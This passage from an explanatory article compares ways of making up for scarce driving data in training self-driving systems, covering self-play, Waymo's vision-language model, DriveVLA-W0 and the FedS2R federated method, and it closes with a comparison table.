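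The self-play model did badly in the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision. The researchers reviewed these runs and found that the imitation model tends to escape by driving fast, while the self-play model gives way and gets stuck. Over all the tests, the imitation model's collisions happened at an average of 5.27 metres per second, and the self-play model's at 1.95. That supports their view that self-play taught a safer style, although these averages don't show what happened in the hardest scenes.

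Most of the benefit came from practising with a teacher rather than from self-play among copies of the model. With the one-path planner, a model that only imitated the small teacher scored 18.6 in HUGSIM, DAgger with a single learner scored 30.1, and self-play scored 33.2. In the team's own simulator, imitation levelled off at around 100 million steps, while self-play kept improving.

The method needs no recorded human paths as labels, but it still needs recordings. The simulated drives began from 335,000 scenes in nuPlan, and the pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights repeated their recorded behaviour. The simulated world is made of boxes and, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge, has no debris, bad weather or strange objects. An overturned lorry would look like any other box, so self-play can teach a car to steer around one, but the car needs real or realistic images to learn to recognise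 it.

### Models pretrained on web images and text

A vision-language model learns from huge numbers of web images and texts before it is trained on any driving data, so it may recognise things that no car in the fleet has recorded. Waymo trained one for driving using Gemini, Google's general AI model. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane. A planner that considers only free space might steer the car past it, while the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

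Waymo doesn't use this model to steer, because it is too slow and estimates positions poorly. If the model takes one second to answer, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in that time. A faster component controls the car using combined readings from cameras, lidar and radar, and the vision-language model adds hints about what the scene means.

Waymo also cites a police officer's hand signals at a crash site as something the slower model can interpret. Three months after publishing that example, it issued its November 2026 recall over cars that might not stay stopped for such signals. The recall doesn't show where the fault lay, since the faster component may have failed to act on a correct hint, but the problem is evidently not solved.

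Some developers train such models to drive directly. *DriveVLA-W0*, by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Yinwang, used pretrained models with seven or eight billion parameters. When these learned only from recorded paths, they could do worse than much smaller models designed for driving. The team's remedy was to train them to predict future camera images as well as paths. It tested this on a private collection of 70 million images, 680 times as many as in the open benchmark. Web pretraining can reduce the need for driving data, but the team that applied it most directly still used a large amount of it.

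### Open and pooled datasets

The most direct remedy is for owners of recordings to pool them. This gives every contributor more hours of driving from more varied places, and engineers can look at every clip.

Data owners have reasons not to share their data. In *FedS2R*, Lian, Gómez and López (2025) mention licences that forbid redistribution, especially for generative AI, and companies whose offices work under different national copyright laws. Such limits can apply even to synthetic images, because their makers used proprietary software and sometimes copied the layout of real cities.

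*FedS2R* combines federated learning with artificial data to get around this. Each client trains a model to name every pixel in an image, using its own artificial dataset, whose labels come free because a computer drew the scenes. It sends the finished model to the server once. The server then runs all the models on its own unlabelled images and looks for categories on which they disagree. If $p_k^c$ is the share of moving-object pixels that client *k*'s model assigns to category *c*, the disagreement is the standard deviation of these shares divided by their mean:

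$$\gamma^c = \frac{\sigma^c}{\mu^c}$$

Suppose three models assign 1%, 2% and 6% of the same pixels to cyclists. The mean is 3% and the standard deviation is about 2.2%, so their disagreement, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.72. If they assign 60%, 62% and 64% to cars, it is 0.03. The server therefore uses a language model to describe street scenes with cyclists and an image generator to draw them, then adds the pictures to the training set. The clients' models are then used to train a new shared model.

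On five sets of real street images, the shared model beat every client's own model and came within 2 points of one trained on all the data together. Points measure the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over categories, with 100 for a perfect match. But the method finds only categories that at least one client's model recognises. If no model has learned to recognise wheelchairs, all the shares are zero and the server detects no disagreement.

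### The remedies side by side

The table compares these methods with federated learning among companies and among cars. The middle columns cover the five ways driving data can be scarce.

| Method | Hours | Critical events | Labels | Places and weather | Data others hold | Who must trust whom | Used at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-triggered upload | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | If car owners agree | Owners trust the maker with their clips | Yes, by Tesla |
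| Simulated and rebuilt scenes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Engineers trust the simulator | Yes, by Waymo |
| Generated video | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Engineers trust the generator | Waymo uses it, benefit unmeasured |
| Self-play | Yes | Between road users | Yes | No | No | Engineers trust the simulator and its rewards | Research only for camera-based models |
| Web-pretrained models | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | The carmaker trusts the model's developer | Waymo uses one for hints |
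| Pooled or open data | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Contributors trust everyone with access | Yes, in research |
| Federated, among companies | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Companies trust each other's updates | NVIDIA's platform, with two clients |
| Federated, among cars | Yes | Poorly | No | Yes | Yes | Owners trust the maker's software, and the maker trusts the cars' updates | No public case for driving models |

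The entries are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range. For example, simulation can supply any number of hours, but only of the kinds of scene its makers have recorded or thought of. Event-triggered upload gets "partly" for labels because each clip includes the driver's actions but not the names and positions of objects.

A company can use simulation and self-play without anyone else's agreement, a practical advantage that can be easy to miss in a comparison focused on data. Federated learning needs cooperation and ways to deal with bad updates, and its results depend on who takes part. Pooling data needs even more trust, because a contributor can't take a recording back once others have copied it.

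Engineers can also use an uploaded clip in several of the other methods, for example by rebuilding it in a simulator or checking a generator's output against it, while a federated update improves only the model that the cars were training at the time. Federated learning looks better when clips aren't allowed to leave the car or the country, because simulation can't reveal what they contain.
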